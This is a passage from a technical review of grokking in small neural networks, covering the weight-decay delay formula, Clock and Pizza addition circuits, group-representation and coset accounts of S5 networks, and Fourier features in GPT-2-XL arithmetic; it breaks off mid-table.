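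Let η be the learning rate and λ the weight decay. At each step, weight decay multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ. The squared length V of the weight vector is therefore multiplied by (1 − ηλ)², which is close to 1 − 2ηλ when ηλ is small. If nothing else acts on the weights, then T steps after memorization

V = V_mem · e^(−2ηλT),

where V_mem is the squared length at memorization. Suppose the network generalizes when V has fallen to V_post. Solving for T gives

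T = ln(V_mem / V_post) / (2ηλ).

The logarithm appears because the decay is exponential, so every tenfold fall takes the same number of steps. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, a tenfold fall in the squared length takes 2.303/0.002, or about 1,150 steps.

Truong and colleagues use ηλ as the rate for the squared length, without the factor of 2, which would give about 2,300 steps. They claim their law only up to a constant factor, so the missing 2 doesn't affect its form, but it does invalidate one of their interpretations. The squared length in their networks shrank at a rate of about 0.0014 per step, and they conclude that Adam speeds up the decay by 41% compared with a rate of 0.001. Weight decay alone would give 0.002, so the squared length actually shrank about 30% more slowly than under weight decay alone, as one would expect if the network keeps rebuilding part of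 its weights to keep fitting the data.

The formula predicts the direction of change well. Across 49 runs of modular addition with different moduli, the calculated and measured delays had a correlation of 0.91. The sizes match less closely. The table compares averages for transformers trained on half of all pairs, with the multiplication figure worked out from the lengths and rate that Truong and colleagues report:

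| Task | Delay from the formula (steps) | Measured delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 53 | 1,679 | 2,086 |
| Addition modulo 97 | 1,322 | 950 |
| Addition modulo 127 | 1,004 | 585 |
| Multiplication modulo 97 | about 2,050 | 3,320 |

From modulus 53 to 127 the formula has the delay falling by 40%, but it fell by 72%.

With weight decay between 0.1 and 1, all 40 runs grokked, and the time to generalize fell from 12,700 to 2,100 steps as weight decay increased. At 2, only 3 of 10 runs grokked, and at 5 none did, apparently because the weights never became large. At 0.01 and below, no network grokked within 15,000 steps. This isn't evidence that they never would, because the formula implies a wait of at least 100,000 steps at 0.01. With no weight decay, the formula implies that a network never generalizes, but one did in Power and colleagues' run. Truong and colleagues accept that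 grokking without weight decay may need a separate explanation.

The law is weakest at predicting the effect of the learning rate. Lowering the rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 should make generalization take about 20 times as long, but the average time rose from 840 to about 100,000 steps, a factor of roughly 120. To explain the difference, the logarithm in the formula would have to be six times as large, which would turn a tenfold fall in squared length into a millionfold one. Truong and colleagues suggest that other terms matter at low learning rates, but they don't show that these terms are large enough.

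They also derived that generalization can be delayed only if the weight vector is longer at memorization than after generalization. They tested this on sparse parity, the task on which Barak and colleagues had found hidden progress. In 15 runs, the squared length of the weight vector at the end of training was 1.6 to 2 times its value when the network first fitted its training data, and generalization was never delayed. This agrees with the law but is a mild test, because plentiful data removes the delay on many tasks, and Barak and colleagues had seen grokking on sparse parity with a limited training set.

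### Two speeds and the size of the model

The delay can also be described as a race between memorizing and generalizing. Song and Ye, again in a single preprint, measured how long a transformer takes to fit random answers, which it can only memorize, and how long it takes to generalize on modular division. If it generalizes faster than it memorizes, there should be no delay.

Memorization time depends on how much of the model's capacity the data would fill. Half the division table modulo 97 has 4,656 entries, each with 99 possible output symbols, so storing them takes 4,656 × log₂ 99, or about 31,000 bits. Song and Ye estimated that their models store 0.785 bits per parameter, which means that about 39,000 parameters could hold the table. Let f be the fraction of capacity that the data would fill, P the number of parameters and p the prime. The measured times, in epochs, roughly follow

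time to memorize ≈ 2.94 · e^(15.5 f)

time to generalize ≈ 8.02 × 10⁸ · p^(−0.452) · P^(−1.11).

For p = 97, these laws give very different outcomes for a model with twice the necessary capacity and one with ten times as much:

| Capacity | Time to memorize | Time to generalize | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice what the table needs | about 6,800 epochs | about 370 epochs | No delay |
| Ten times what the table needs | about 14 epochs | about 60 epochs | Delay |

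Larger models memorize and generalize faster, but memorization speeds up far more. This explains why small models can generalize without delay. For the ten primes in the study, the model size at which the two measured times cross predicted almost perfectly the order of the sizes at which consistent grokking began. However, it overestimated those sizes by about 48%, and the error changed with the training settings, so the method needs recalibrating whenever those settings change.

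Song and Ye fitted the laws to primes up to 139 and extrapolated them to larger primes. Above about 168 (95% interval 149 to 193), the two curves no longer cross, so no model should grok consistently, whatever its size. The predicted trend was right but the boundary was approximate, since some models still grokked consistently at 173, 181 and 191, while none of the sampled sizes did at 193, 197 or 199.

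### Forecasts and diagnostics

*Predicting Grokking Long Before It Happens* (Notsawo et al., 2023) proposed a way to predict grokking from the first few epochs, so that researchers would not have to run every combination of settings to the end. The method applies a Fourier transform to the early learning curve to measure its slow oscillations. Certain oscillations indicated that the network would grok if trained for much longer. The method predicts whether a network will grok, but not at which step.

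Truong and colleagues estimate the delay by fitting a curve to the length of the weights over the first 50 to 100 steps after memorization. They take the decay rate and the level at which the length will settle from this curve and put both into the formula. On 60 networks with identical settings, the estimates were off by 34.6% on average and were too high for 57 of the networks. The delays themselves varied by only about 19% around their mean, so guessing the average of a few earlier runs every time would have given an error of about 15%. The formula could still be useful for settings nobody has tried, but the test on these 60 networks doesn't show whether it is.

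Hwang and Park propose a diagnostic based on the symmetries of the task. For addition, a network should give the same answer to a + b as to b + a, and the same answer to (a + b) + c as to a + (b + c). They measured how far a network's predictions violated such rules. In 20 runs per task, networks whose violation fell below a certain level went on to perfect test accuracy, and those that stayed above it generally did not. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, since a network that adds correctly obeys the rules of addition. The diagnostic is informative only if the violation falls clearly before accuracy rises, and Hwang and Park describe the two changes as happening together.

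Neither Truong and colleagues nor Song and Ye report making a forecast before starting the run it was about. Song and Ye come closest, because they fitted their laws to smaller primes and checked them on larger ones. Hampton and colleagues preregistered how they would measure the time to generalize, but not how long it would be. The clearest advance predictions are still those of Varma and colleagues, who predicted kinds of behaviour rather than when generalization would happen.

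### Taking the delay away

Several of the theories suggest ways to reduce the delay. Liu and colleagues almost eliminated grokking on an arithmetic task by fixing the norm of the weights at a small value. Prieto and colleagues removed the part of the gradient that only scales the logits. *Grokfast*, a method Lee and colleagues published in 2024, amplifies the slowly varying part of the gradient and can speed up generalization by up to 50 times.

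Yildirim (2026), in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, changed the network's architecture before training. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running vector of activations, the residual stream. Yildirim rescaled this vector to length 1 after every addition, so that only its direction could carry information. He also rescaled the output weights and multiplied the resulting logits by 10, which kept every logit between −10 and 10. In this single-author preprint, the change removed the plateau from addition modulo 113, and training and test accuracy rose together:

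| Learning rate | Ordinary network with layer normalization | Activations fixed to length 1, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 54,160 epochs | 2,480 epochs |
| 0.0006 | 7,800 epochs | 820 epochs |

Layer normalization is the usual way to keep activations in a stable range, but the network can still rescale them afterwards with learned weights. The ordinary network generalized seven times sooner when the learning rate was six times higher, close to what the delay law implies, so part of the delay came from slow training.

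The altered networks still computed with waves. When Yildirim kept only their five strongest frequencies, they retained more than 99% of their accuracy. He also found that bounding the logits alone did not remove the plateau from the ordinary network, and he thinks this is because the network could still enlarge its internal activations.

Fixing the attention at one third for each of the three input symbols also removed the delay in networks with layer normalization. Addition doesn't depend on the order of the numbers, so the network doesn't need to vary its attention.

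The spherical constraint hurt generalization on the S5 table of rearrangements, where order matters. All 20 constrained networks fitted their training data, but none generalized within 100,000 epochs, whereas 16 of 20 ordinary networks did. If the constraint merely made optimization easier, it would have helped here too. Yildirim argues that the sphere suits modular arithmetic because the task's solutions lie on circles. He also suggests that the constraint works by removing the difference in weight length on which the delay law depends, but this is less certain because the sphere fixes the length of the activations, while the law concerns the weights.

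### Which change does the work?

Yildirim's intervention altered several things at once. Hampton and colleagues separated them in a study of 960 runs, 160 of which covered every combination of four changes: fixing the activations to length 1, normalizing the output weights, multiplying the logits by 10, and using weight decay. They trained ten networks per combination on addition modulo 113 and counted how many passed 95% test accuracy within 50,000 epochs. The epochs shown are averages over the successful runs:

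| Output layer | Free activations, no weight decay | Free activations, weight decay | Fixed length, no weight decay | Fixed length, weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 (44,100) | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 (4,500) |
| Logits × 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 (21,900) | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 (2,760) |
| Normalized weights | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 (24,680) | 9 of 10 (911) | 10 of 10 (660) |
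| Normalized weights, logits × 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 (9,420) | 10 of 10 (1,240) | 10 of 10 (820) |

Fixing the length of the activations is neither necessary nor sufficient to remove the delay. With weight decay, it made networks generalize 8 to 37 times faster. Without weight decay, it worked only if the output weights were normalized too. Every successful combination limits growth in scale, which is consistent with the view that unlimited growth delays generalization. The experiment doesn't show whether the benefit comes from the geometry of the sphere or from smaller numbers entering the output layer, because the constraint changes both.

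Another part of the study gave networks sines and cosines in their embeddings from the start, at the five frequencies Nanda and colleagues had found in theirs. Without weight decay or any other change, test accuracy never rose above chance in any of ten such networks. With weight decay, 8 of 10 generalized, after about 28,550 epochs on average. Finding suitable waves for the embedding is therefore not the only slow step, because the rest of the network still has to learn to use them.

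The full spherical design, with these waves built in and no weight decay, worked reliably in only some cases. It succeeded in all ten runs for addition modulo 97 and all ten for multiplication modulo 113, but in only one of ten for subtraction modulo 113 and none for addition modulo 59. Spherical networks with 10 or more layers never generalized within the limit, although ordinary networks of the same depth sometimes did.

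Early generalization did not always last. Hampton and colleagues trained 25 two-layer networks with the spherical design and 25 without it for the full 50,000 epochs. All 50 passed 95% test accuracy at some point, the spherical ones after about 1,600 epochs on average and the ordinary ones after about 18,400. At the end of training, 20 of the spherical networks and 23 of the ordinary ones were still above 95%.

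## Do other networks and other tasks lead to the same algorithm?

Other networks and tasks lead to related but not identical algorithms. Some networks add with the Clock algorithm and others with the Pizza algorithm, and networks trained on other operations use structures that generalize waves on a circle. The universality hypothesis is the idea that networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits. If it holds, researchers can use a circuit found in one network to predict what they will find in others, rather than having to analyze each network separately.

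### Adding with midpoints

Zhong and colleagues compared one-layer transformers that had ordinary attention with ones that had fixed attention on addition modulo 59. Both kinds learned the task and placed the numbers on circles, but the networks with fixed attention used the Pizza algorithm, which works with the point halfway between the two numbers' positions.

A clock face shows why the midpoint is useful. The midpoint of the straight line from 10 to 3 lies near the centre, in the direction halfway between 12 and 1. The midpoint of 12 and 1 lies in the same direction but close to the rim, and the midpoint of 5 and 8 lies in the opposite direction. All three pairs add up to 1 modulo 12, and their midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Every other sum has its own line, so the network only has to identify which line the midpoint is closest to. The regions around the lines look like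 slices of a pizza.

The neurons then have to double the midpoint's angle, which sends both ends of a line to the same place. Absolute values can do the doubling, because

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t,

with an error of at most about 0.17. Setting t to w(a+b)/2 and multiplying by the midpoint's distance from the centre, |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, gives

½ |cos wa + cos wb| − ½ |sin wa + sin wb| ≈ |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b)).

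A similar expression produces the sine, and the output weights turn the two into the Pizza score for each candidate, |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c)).

The Clock algorithm has to multiply its inputs, but the Pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, each of which two ordinary neurons can compute. Yip and colleagues later explained how trained networks spread this computation over many neurons.

The Pizza algorithm has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although their sums differ. No two numbers are exactly opposite modulo 59, but some pairs come close. Using several circles helps, because a pair nearly opposite on one circle is usually closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues reduced a Pizza network's embedding to a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. It was 91.4% with three circles and 100%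 with six. A Clock network needed only three circles to reach 100%.

### Telling the two apart

A Clock and a Pizza can't be told apart by their accuracy or by a plot of the embedding, which shows circles in both cases. Zhong and colleagues therefore defined two measurements to distinguish them.

The first, gradient symmetricity, is the average cosine of the angle between a logit's gradients with respect to the embeddings of a and b. In a Pizza network, the logit depends only on the midpoint of the two embeddings, so moving either one has the same effect. In the Clock formula, the gradient of the logit for c points in the direction w(c−b) for the first number and w(c−a) for the second, and these differ unless a equals b. Gradient symmetricity was 99.4% for the network with fixed attention and 33.4% for the one with ordinary attention. A network that followed the Clock formula exactly would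 average about zero, so the second network may not be a pure Clock.

The second measurement, distance irrelevance, uses the logit of the right answer. In a Pizza network this logit depends strongly on a − b, because it is multiplied by a factor that depends on a − b. Zhong and colleagues calculated how much the logit varies among pairs with the same difference, and divided by how much it varies over all pairs. A value near zero means that a − b almost entirely determines the logit. Pizza networks typically score below 0.4 and Clock networks above it. The example Pizza network scored 0.17, and the example Clock network scored 0.85.

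With these measurements, Zhong and colleagues could classify many networks automatically and find out what decides between the algorithms. They mixed ordinary and fixed attention in varying proportions:

attention used = α · (learned attention) + (1 − α) · (fixed attention).

The networks were mostly Pizzas at low α and mostly Clocks at high α, with a fairly sharp transition between them. In wider networks, the transition came at a higher α. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width benefits the layer of neurons more than the attention heads, since a head assigns only one weight to each number regardless of width. Some networks near the transition may be hybrids, with a Clock on one circle and a Pizza on another.

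Many networks did not arrange the numbers in clean circles. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task passed a strict test of circularity, and the share was 6% to 12% for those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a looping three-dimensional curve, which Zhong and colleagues did not explain. A network that narrowly fails the test could still compute mostly with circles, so the percentages don't show how common other algorithms are.

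An explanation of one architecture may therefore be wrong for a similar one trained on the same data, even if the two have the same accuracy and similar embeddings. Extending the Clock explanation to a new network requires checking how that network combines its two inputs.

### Replacing numbers with matrices

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set with a rule for combining any two of its elements. The rule must be associative, one element must leave all the others unchanged, and every element must have an inverse that undoes it. The 120 rearrangements of five objects form the group S5. Combining two of them means doing one after the other, and unlike in addition, the order matters.

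Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed an algorithm that works for any finite group. It uses a representation, which assigns a matrix to every element so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined element. For addition modulo 4, the matrices can be quarter turns:

| Number | Turn | First row | Second row | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 2 |
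| 1 | quarter | 0, −1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 2 | half | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | −2 |
| 3 | three quarters | 0, 1 | −1, 0 | 0 |

Multiplying the matrices of 2 and 3 gives the matrix of 1, which matches 2 + 3 = 1 modulo 4. To score a candidate, one multiplies the result by the inverse of the candidate's matrix and takes the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. For 2 + 3, the candidates 0, 1, 2 and 3 score 0, 2, 0 and −2. The right answer always scores highest because its inverse cancels the rotation, leaving the matrix with the largest trace.

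For addition modulo 113, the matrix for a is a rotation by the angle wa, and the trace is 2cos(w(a+b−c)). The Clock algorithm is therefore a special case, with one representation for each frequency.

Every finite group has a fixed list of irreducible representations, which can't be split into smaller ones. Apart from the trivial one, S5 has six, with matrices of size 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. The smallest, called the sign, assigns +1 to rearrangements made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest. The standard representation, which has size 4, permutes five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space, much as the rearrangements of three objects turn and flip an equilateral triangle.

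Chughtai and colleagues trained a network with one layer of 128 neurons on S5 and found that it used only the sign and the standard representation:

- Two patterns, the traces of these two representations, accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the 120 logits. Replacing the logits with the two patterns lowered the loss by 70%.
- The embeddings used 17 independent directions out of a possible 120, exactly as many as the entries of a 4 × 4 matrix and a single number require.
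- Of the 128 neurons, 119 belonged to the standard representation and 7 to the sign, and 2 were never active.
- Removing the part of the neurons' output that matched the standard matrix of the combined element raised the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, worse than guessing.

The third step in such an account, how the neurons multiply two matrices, remained unexplained. In the neurons of the standard representation, the matrix of the combined element accounted for only 11.3% of the variance, and most of the rest depended on one input alone.

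### The same family, different members

Chughtai and colleagues then trained networks on seven groups, with two architectures and four random starting points each. By their measures, all the networks used representations, but not the same ones. Across 50 starting points on S5, most networks ended up with two representations, usually the sign and the standard one, while others used more. None used the representation of size 6. Networks also acquired the representations in different orders.

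Chughtai and colleagues therefore distinguish weak universality, in which networks draw on one family of solutions, from strong universality, in which networks trained in similar ways learn the same features and circuits. Their results support the weak form and contradict the strong one. They compare the family to a periodic table, which would list the possible features but not show which ones a given network contains.

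The researchers expected networks to prefer simpler representations, but a representation's dimension was a poor predictor of whether networks learned it. S5 has two four-dimensional representations: the standard one, and the standard one multiplied by the sign of the permutation. Networks learned the first far more often, even though the second performed better for the same total weight.

### Sorting rearrangements into cosets

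In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same architecture on S5 and on S6, the group of 720 rearrangements of six objects. They found no evidence that the neurons multiply matrices, except in the sign representation, where each matrix is a single number. They argue that the neurons sort rearrangements into cosets.

A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group, such as the 24 rearrangements in S5 that do not move the object in place 1. Combining each of them with the same rearrangement gives a coset. Depending on the order in which they are combined, the coset contains either all the rearrangements that move the object in place 1 to a particular place, or all those that move the object in a particular place to place 1.

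Stander and colleagues illustrate the method with a neuron that checks for a single move. Suppose the question is whether the combined rearrangement moves an object from place 5 to place 1. The rearrangement carried out first moves it from place 5 to some place j. The second brings whatever is in some place i to place 1. The object arrives only if i and j are the same place. The neuron adds one number for i and one for j:

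| | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 | Place 4 | Place 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number added for i | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Number added for j | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The two numbers cancel when i equals j. Otherwise their sum is positive or negative. A neuron passes on only positive sums, so a second neuron with reversed signs is needed for the negative ones. Together the two neurons compute the absolute value of the sum, which is zero only if the object arrives in place 1. Checking all 25 combinations of starting and final places identifies the rearrangement.

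To test this, Stander and colleagues measured how much each neuron's input varied within the cosets of each of the 156 subgroups of S5. In 128 networks trained on S5 and 100 trained on S6, more than 99.2% of neurons showed some concentration on cosets, and most of these had inputs that were almost constant within each coset. Removing the neurons that showed no such concentration left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S5 networks.

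They also changed the networks in ways for which the coset account makes specific predictions. These are the averages over the 128 networks:

| Change | Prediction | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.99% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Reverse the sign of both inputs to the neurons | no harm, since they still cancel | 100% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Reverse the sign of one input | failure | 0% | 22.4 |
| Swap the two embeddings | failure | 1% | 4.76 |
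| Neurons output absolute values | no harm, or an improvement | 100% | 3.7 × 10⁻¹³ |

The last result is the most striking, because the representation account gives no reason to expect it.

Much of the evidence that these networks use representations also fits the explanation that they use cosets. For the standard representation, the trace of a rearrangement's matrix is one less than the number of objects it leaves in place. The trace for a candidate c is therefore one less than the number of objects that c and the right answer send to the same place. A network that checks moves one at a time could produce logits that follow this count without multiplying matrices.

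### A joint account and its proofs

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, examined the same kind of network and concluded that both accounts describe individual neurons correctly but leave out how the neurons work together. For example, many choices of numbers sum to zero when i equals j, but some of them also sum to nearly zero in other cases, which would make a network fail.

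In their account, all 25 neurons of a circuit share one list of five numbers, such as v = (4, 2, 0, −2, −4) in Stander and colleagues' illustration. Each neuron checks one move and outputs v_i − v_j if this is positive, and zero otherwise. A positive output means the right answer does not make the move. The output weights therefore subtract 0.8 times the neuron's output from every candidate that makes the move, and add 0.2 times the output to every other candidate.

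With these numbers, the right answer scores 8 for every pair of inputs, and every other candidate scores 6 or less. So the 25 neurons are enough to combine any two of the 120 rearrangements.

The circuit accounts for both earlier findings. Lists of five numbers that add up to zero form the four-dimensional space of the standard representation, so every neuron belongs to that representation. Each input can contribute only five different values to a neuron, one for each coset. Other representations need other sets of points, and the size of those sets explains why networks rarely learned the second representation of size 4. The standard representation uses a set of 5 points, so its circuit takes 5² = 25 neurons. The second needs at least 10 points and therefore at least 100 neurons, most of the 128 available.

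Wu and colleagues tested the three accounts by trying to turn each into a compact proof, which puts a lower bound on a network's accuracy with less computation than running every input. They could not do this for the account based on representations alone, because it does not specify what the neurons do. They tested the other two on 100 networks trained on S5. The coset account gave a bound of 0% for every network. Their own account gave a bound of at least 95% for 45 networks and 0% for about half, in roughly a third of the time needed to run all the inputs. The proof saves time by using the circuit's symmetry. In the idealized circuit, the correct answer leads by the same margin for every pair of inputs, so the proof only has to check one pair and bound how far the real weights depart from the ideal ones.

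On inspection, 55 of the 100 networks fitted the account, and the average bound for these was 91.7%. In the others, the list that should have been shared differed from neuron to neuron, or some of the moves had no neuron. But all 100 networks had neurons that each belonged to a single representation and sorted their inputs into cosets, so those two properties do not guarantee the full circuit.

A bound of 0% does not refute the coset account, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been harsher than necessary. They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which the coset account could not be true, and the results still favored the account. The original intervention results are therefore only weak evidence for the account, although different results could have refuted it.

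### Approximate cosets

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that Clocks and Pizzas are two versions of one abstract algorithm and that cosets connect modular addition to rearrangements. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, which splits a calculation into smaller ones when the modulus is a product of numbers with no common factor. For example, 91 is 7 × 13, and 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder restricts the answer to a coset (3, 10, 17 and so on for the first), and the two cosets share only 10.

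Because a prime modulus has no factors to use, McCracken and colleagues define an approximate coset as a set of numbers that lie close together on the circle of one frequency. For example, with modulus 113 and frequency 14, the number 17 and its four nearest neighbors are 1, 9, 17, 25 and 33. At frequency 35 they are 17, 46, 59, 88 and 101, so only 17 belongs to both sets. Real neurons respond over a much wider stretch, about half the circle, and the network needs several frequencies to single out the answer.

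They also proved how many frequencies are enough. Suppose a network adds up m cosines of equal weight, with frequencies chosen at random, for a modulus n. If

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1),

then with a probability of at least ρ the right answer's logit exceeds every other by more than δm. For n = 113, an even chance of a lead greater than 0.1m takes four frequencies, in line with the three to five that Nanda and colleagues found. For a modulus ten times as large it takes six. The number of frequencies in trained networks also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

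McCracken and colleagues trained transformers and plain networks without attention, with one to four layers. When they replaced the neurons' inputs with fitted waves, the networks still gave the right answers across a wide range of settings. In the deeper layers of transformers, they had to add waves in a + b to the simple waves in a and b. For the modulus 66, which is not prime, all the architectures tended to learn frequencies that produce exact cosets, as expected if the networks approximate the theorem.

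These experiments give good evidence that the first layer computes with waves of single frequencies. Whether the networks then share an algorithm is mostly a matter of definition. Any neuron that follows a wave responds to a set of neighbours on a circle, so the approximate cosets follow from the waves. The abstract algorithm also doesn't specify how the network combines a and b, which is where Clocks and Pizzas differ. McCracken and colleagues leave this open deliberately, and compare the algorithm to a search procedure that programmers can implement in several ways. Their extension to all groups is a conjecture, since they tested only modular addition and relied on the work of Stander and colleagues for rearrangements.

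*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) makes a related argument about shapes. A pair of numbers gives two angles, and all pairs of angles form a torus, the surface of a ring. The midpoints in a Pizza network fill a disc, which the paper derives as a projection of that torus. It concludes that networks with ordinary and fixed attention tend to produce logits of the same shape, although their intermediate layers look different.

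### Multiplication as addition of exponents

Furuta and colleagues found that networks trained on modular multiplication use all frequencies, whereas networks trained on addition use only a few. Multiplication therefore seemed to be a clearer exception, but *The Discrete-Log Clock* traces the difference to the order in which one lists the numbers.

Modulo 7, the powers of 3 run through all the nonzero numbers. The exponent that produces a number is its discrete logarithm:

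| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 3 modulo 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

To multiply 4 by 5 modulo 7, we write both as powers of 3 and add their exponents, which are also 4 and 5. The sum is 9, which leaves 3 when divided by 6, and the number with exponent 3 is 6. Direct multiplication agrees, since 20 leaves 6 when divided by 7. We add the exponents modulo 6 because 3⁶ leaves 1 when divided by 7, so the powers of 3 start repeating.

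A network can therefore multiply with a Clock if it arranges the numbers on its circle in the order 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5. The cosine for the exponent n is cos(2πn/6), so the values around the circle are 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5 and 0.5, which form one smooth wave. When the numbers are listed from 1 to 6 instead, the values are 1, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −1, and the wave is no longer visible.

An ordinary Fourier transform takes the numbers in their usual order, which spreads the signal over all frequencies. For a prime modulus p, the cosine and sine of one wave in the exponents, taken together, contain every ordinary frequency with equal strength. This is a standard result about Gauss sums.

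*The Discrete-Log Clock* compares the two orders for a transformer that multiplies modulo 113, with 3 as the base. Its ordinary transform has a period of 112 instead of 113, so the spectrum is nearly flat and not exactly flat:

| Measure | Usual order | Order of exponents |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of the embedding's frequencies | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| Key frequencies | none | 2, 8, 47 and 56 |
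| Neurons with over 85% of their strength at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

Exponents add modulo 112, which is not prime, so they can be split into exact cosets. Frequency 56 takes one value for even exponents and another for odd ones, which separates the squares modulo 113 from the other numbers, much as the sign separates even permutations from odd ones. Frequencies 2 and 8 also merge some exponents, and only frequency 47 gives each exponent its own position.

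The same pattern appeared for ten primes from 59 to 113, and for about 80% of the random starting points tried at 113. The paper doesn't explain the rest. It also reports no ablations, so the evidence that the network relies on these waves is weaker for multiplication than for addition.

A Clock could also handle a polynomial such as (a + b)² + a + b by adding a and b on its circles as usual and storing the polynomial's value for each sum. *The Discrete-Log Clock* mentions a two-layer transformer that learned a^b modulo 41 perfectly, but nobody has yet worked out how it does this.

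### Why training favours waves

A network could fill in the addition table without using waves. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) explain in *Feature emergence via margin maximization* why training tends to produce them. A network's margin is the smallest gap, across all inputs, between the right answer's logit and the highest wrong one. Larger weights always widen the gap, so the comparison is between networks whose weights have the same total size. When the penalty on large weights is very small, the weights that minimize the training loss come close to the largest possible margin.

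Morwani and colleagues studied networks with one layer of neurons that square their inputs. They proved that if such a network has at least 4(p − 1) neurons and trains on the whole table, then in every solution with the largest margin, each neuron's weights contain a single frequency and every frequency occurs in at least one neuron.

The first property follows from how a single neuron contributes to the logits. A neuron with input weights u_a and v_b and output weight w_c adds (u_a + v_b)² · w_c to the logit of c. Averaged over all inputs, the squared terms contribute equally to every candidate's logit, and only 2 · u_a · v_b · w_c favours the right answer. Writing all three sets of weights as sums of waves turns the neuron's average contribution into a sum over frequencies, where each term is a product of three amplitudes. If the neuron divides its weight evenly among four frequencies,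 each amplitude is half as large and each product an eighth as large. The four products add up to half of what a single frequency would give, so concentrating on one frequency is best. The contribution is also largest when the phase of the output wave equals the sum of the two input phases, which is the phase doubling that other researchers observed in trained networks.

The second property follows from how cosines cancel. If a network working modulo 113 uses all 56 frequencies with equal weight, the right answer scores 56 and every wrong answer scores exactly −½, so the right answer leads by slightly more than 1 per frequency. In the earlier example with five frequencies, the lead was 2.41, or about 0.48 per frequency.

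That prediction conflicts with the transformers that Nanda and colleagues analysed, which used three to five frequencies. McCracken and colleagues found that the number of frequencies depends on the architecture. Networks with one layer of neurons and one-hot inputs used every possible frequency, about half as many as the modulus. Adding either a trainable embedding or a second layer reduced the number to a handful, and the researchers don't know why. Margin maximization explains why neurons specialize in single frequencies, but its prediction that every frequency occurs holds only for the simplest architecture.

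Morwani and colleagues proved a corresponding result for groups such as S5, showing that the features with the largest margin come from irreducible representations. Their theorems describe the solution at the end of training, not how training reaches it or how long that takes. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) models the course of training for a similar two-layer network, which learns its frequencies one after another. Its discussion of earlier work still lists, as an open problem, a precise explanation of why Fourier features emerge.

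### What counts as the same algorithm

Several of these disagreements arise because researchers compare networks at different levels of detail:

| Level of description | What networks share | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | The whole table, once they generalize | Nothing |
| Abstract method | Overlapping sets of candidates that single out the answer | Whether the sets are exact or approximate cosets |
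| Building blocks | Waves of one frequency, or single representations | Which ones, and how many |
| Combining the inputs | No common method | Products, absolute values or a mixture |
| Individual weights | Little beyond the relations that the circuit requires | Phases, sizes and the division of labour among neurons |

Chughtai and colleagues' weak universality is about the building blocks networks use, and the Pizza algorithm is a counterexample only to the idea that networks all combine their inputs in the same way. McCracken and colleagues find agreement again by describing the networks more abstractly. All three claims can be true of the same networks, except those without clean waves or circles. Nobody has yet established what those networks share.

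A more abstract description predicts less about a particular network. Knowing that a network uses approximate cosets lets us expect a modest number of frequencies, but not predict what happens when some of its circles are removed. With three circles left, the Clock network still answered every question correctly, while the Pizza network made errors on numbers that lay nearly opposite each other.

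## Do large language models show the same circuits or the same delay?

Large language models also represent numbers as waves, but it is less certain that they combine the waves as the small networks do. Most pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token of a huge body of text, repeats too little of that text to produce the delay seen in the usual kind of grokking.

### Waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10

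Language models mostly do ordinary addition, where 50 + 80 is 130 and nothing wraps around. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers and about 1.5 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it (trained it further) on sums of two numbers up to 260, worded in everyday language, after which it answered 99.74% of held-out sums correctly. GPT-2-XL reads each of these numbers as a single token, so its input does not contain the separate digits.

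Zhou and colleagues turned the activations after each layer into a prediction, as if the network ended there. Between layers 20 and 30, the prediction was usually wrong but often within 10 of the right answer. They also took the Fourier transform of what each layer adds to the logits. The strongest short waves had periods (the distance after which a wave repeats) of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. A wave of period 2 separates even numbers from odd ones, and together with a wave of period 5 it determines the last digit. Much longer waves, with periods of up to 520, raise the logits of numbers of roughly the right size. For 15 + 93, the short waves raise the logits of numbers ending in 8, and the long waves raise those of numbers near 108.

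To test whether the model needs both kinds, Zhou and colleagues removed either the waves with periods above about 10 or the shorter ones:

| Waves removed | From attention and neurons | From attention only | From neurons only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 5.9% correct | 99.1% | 35.9% |
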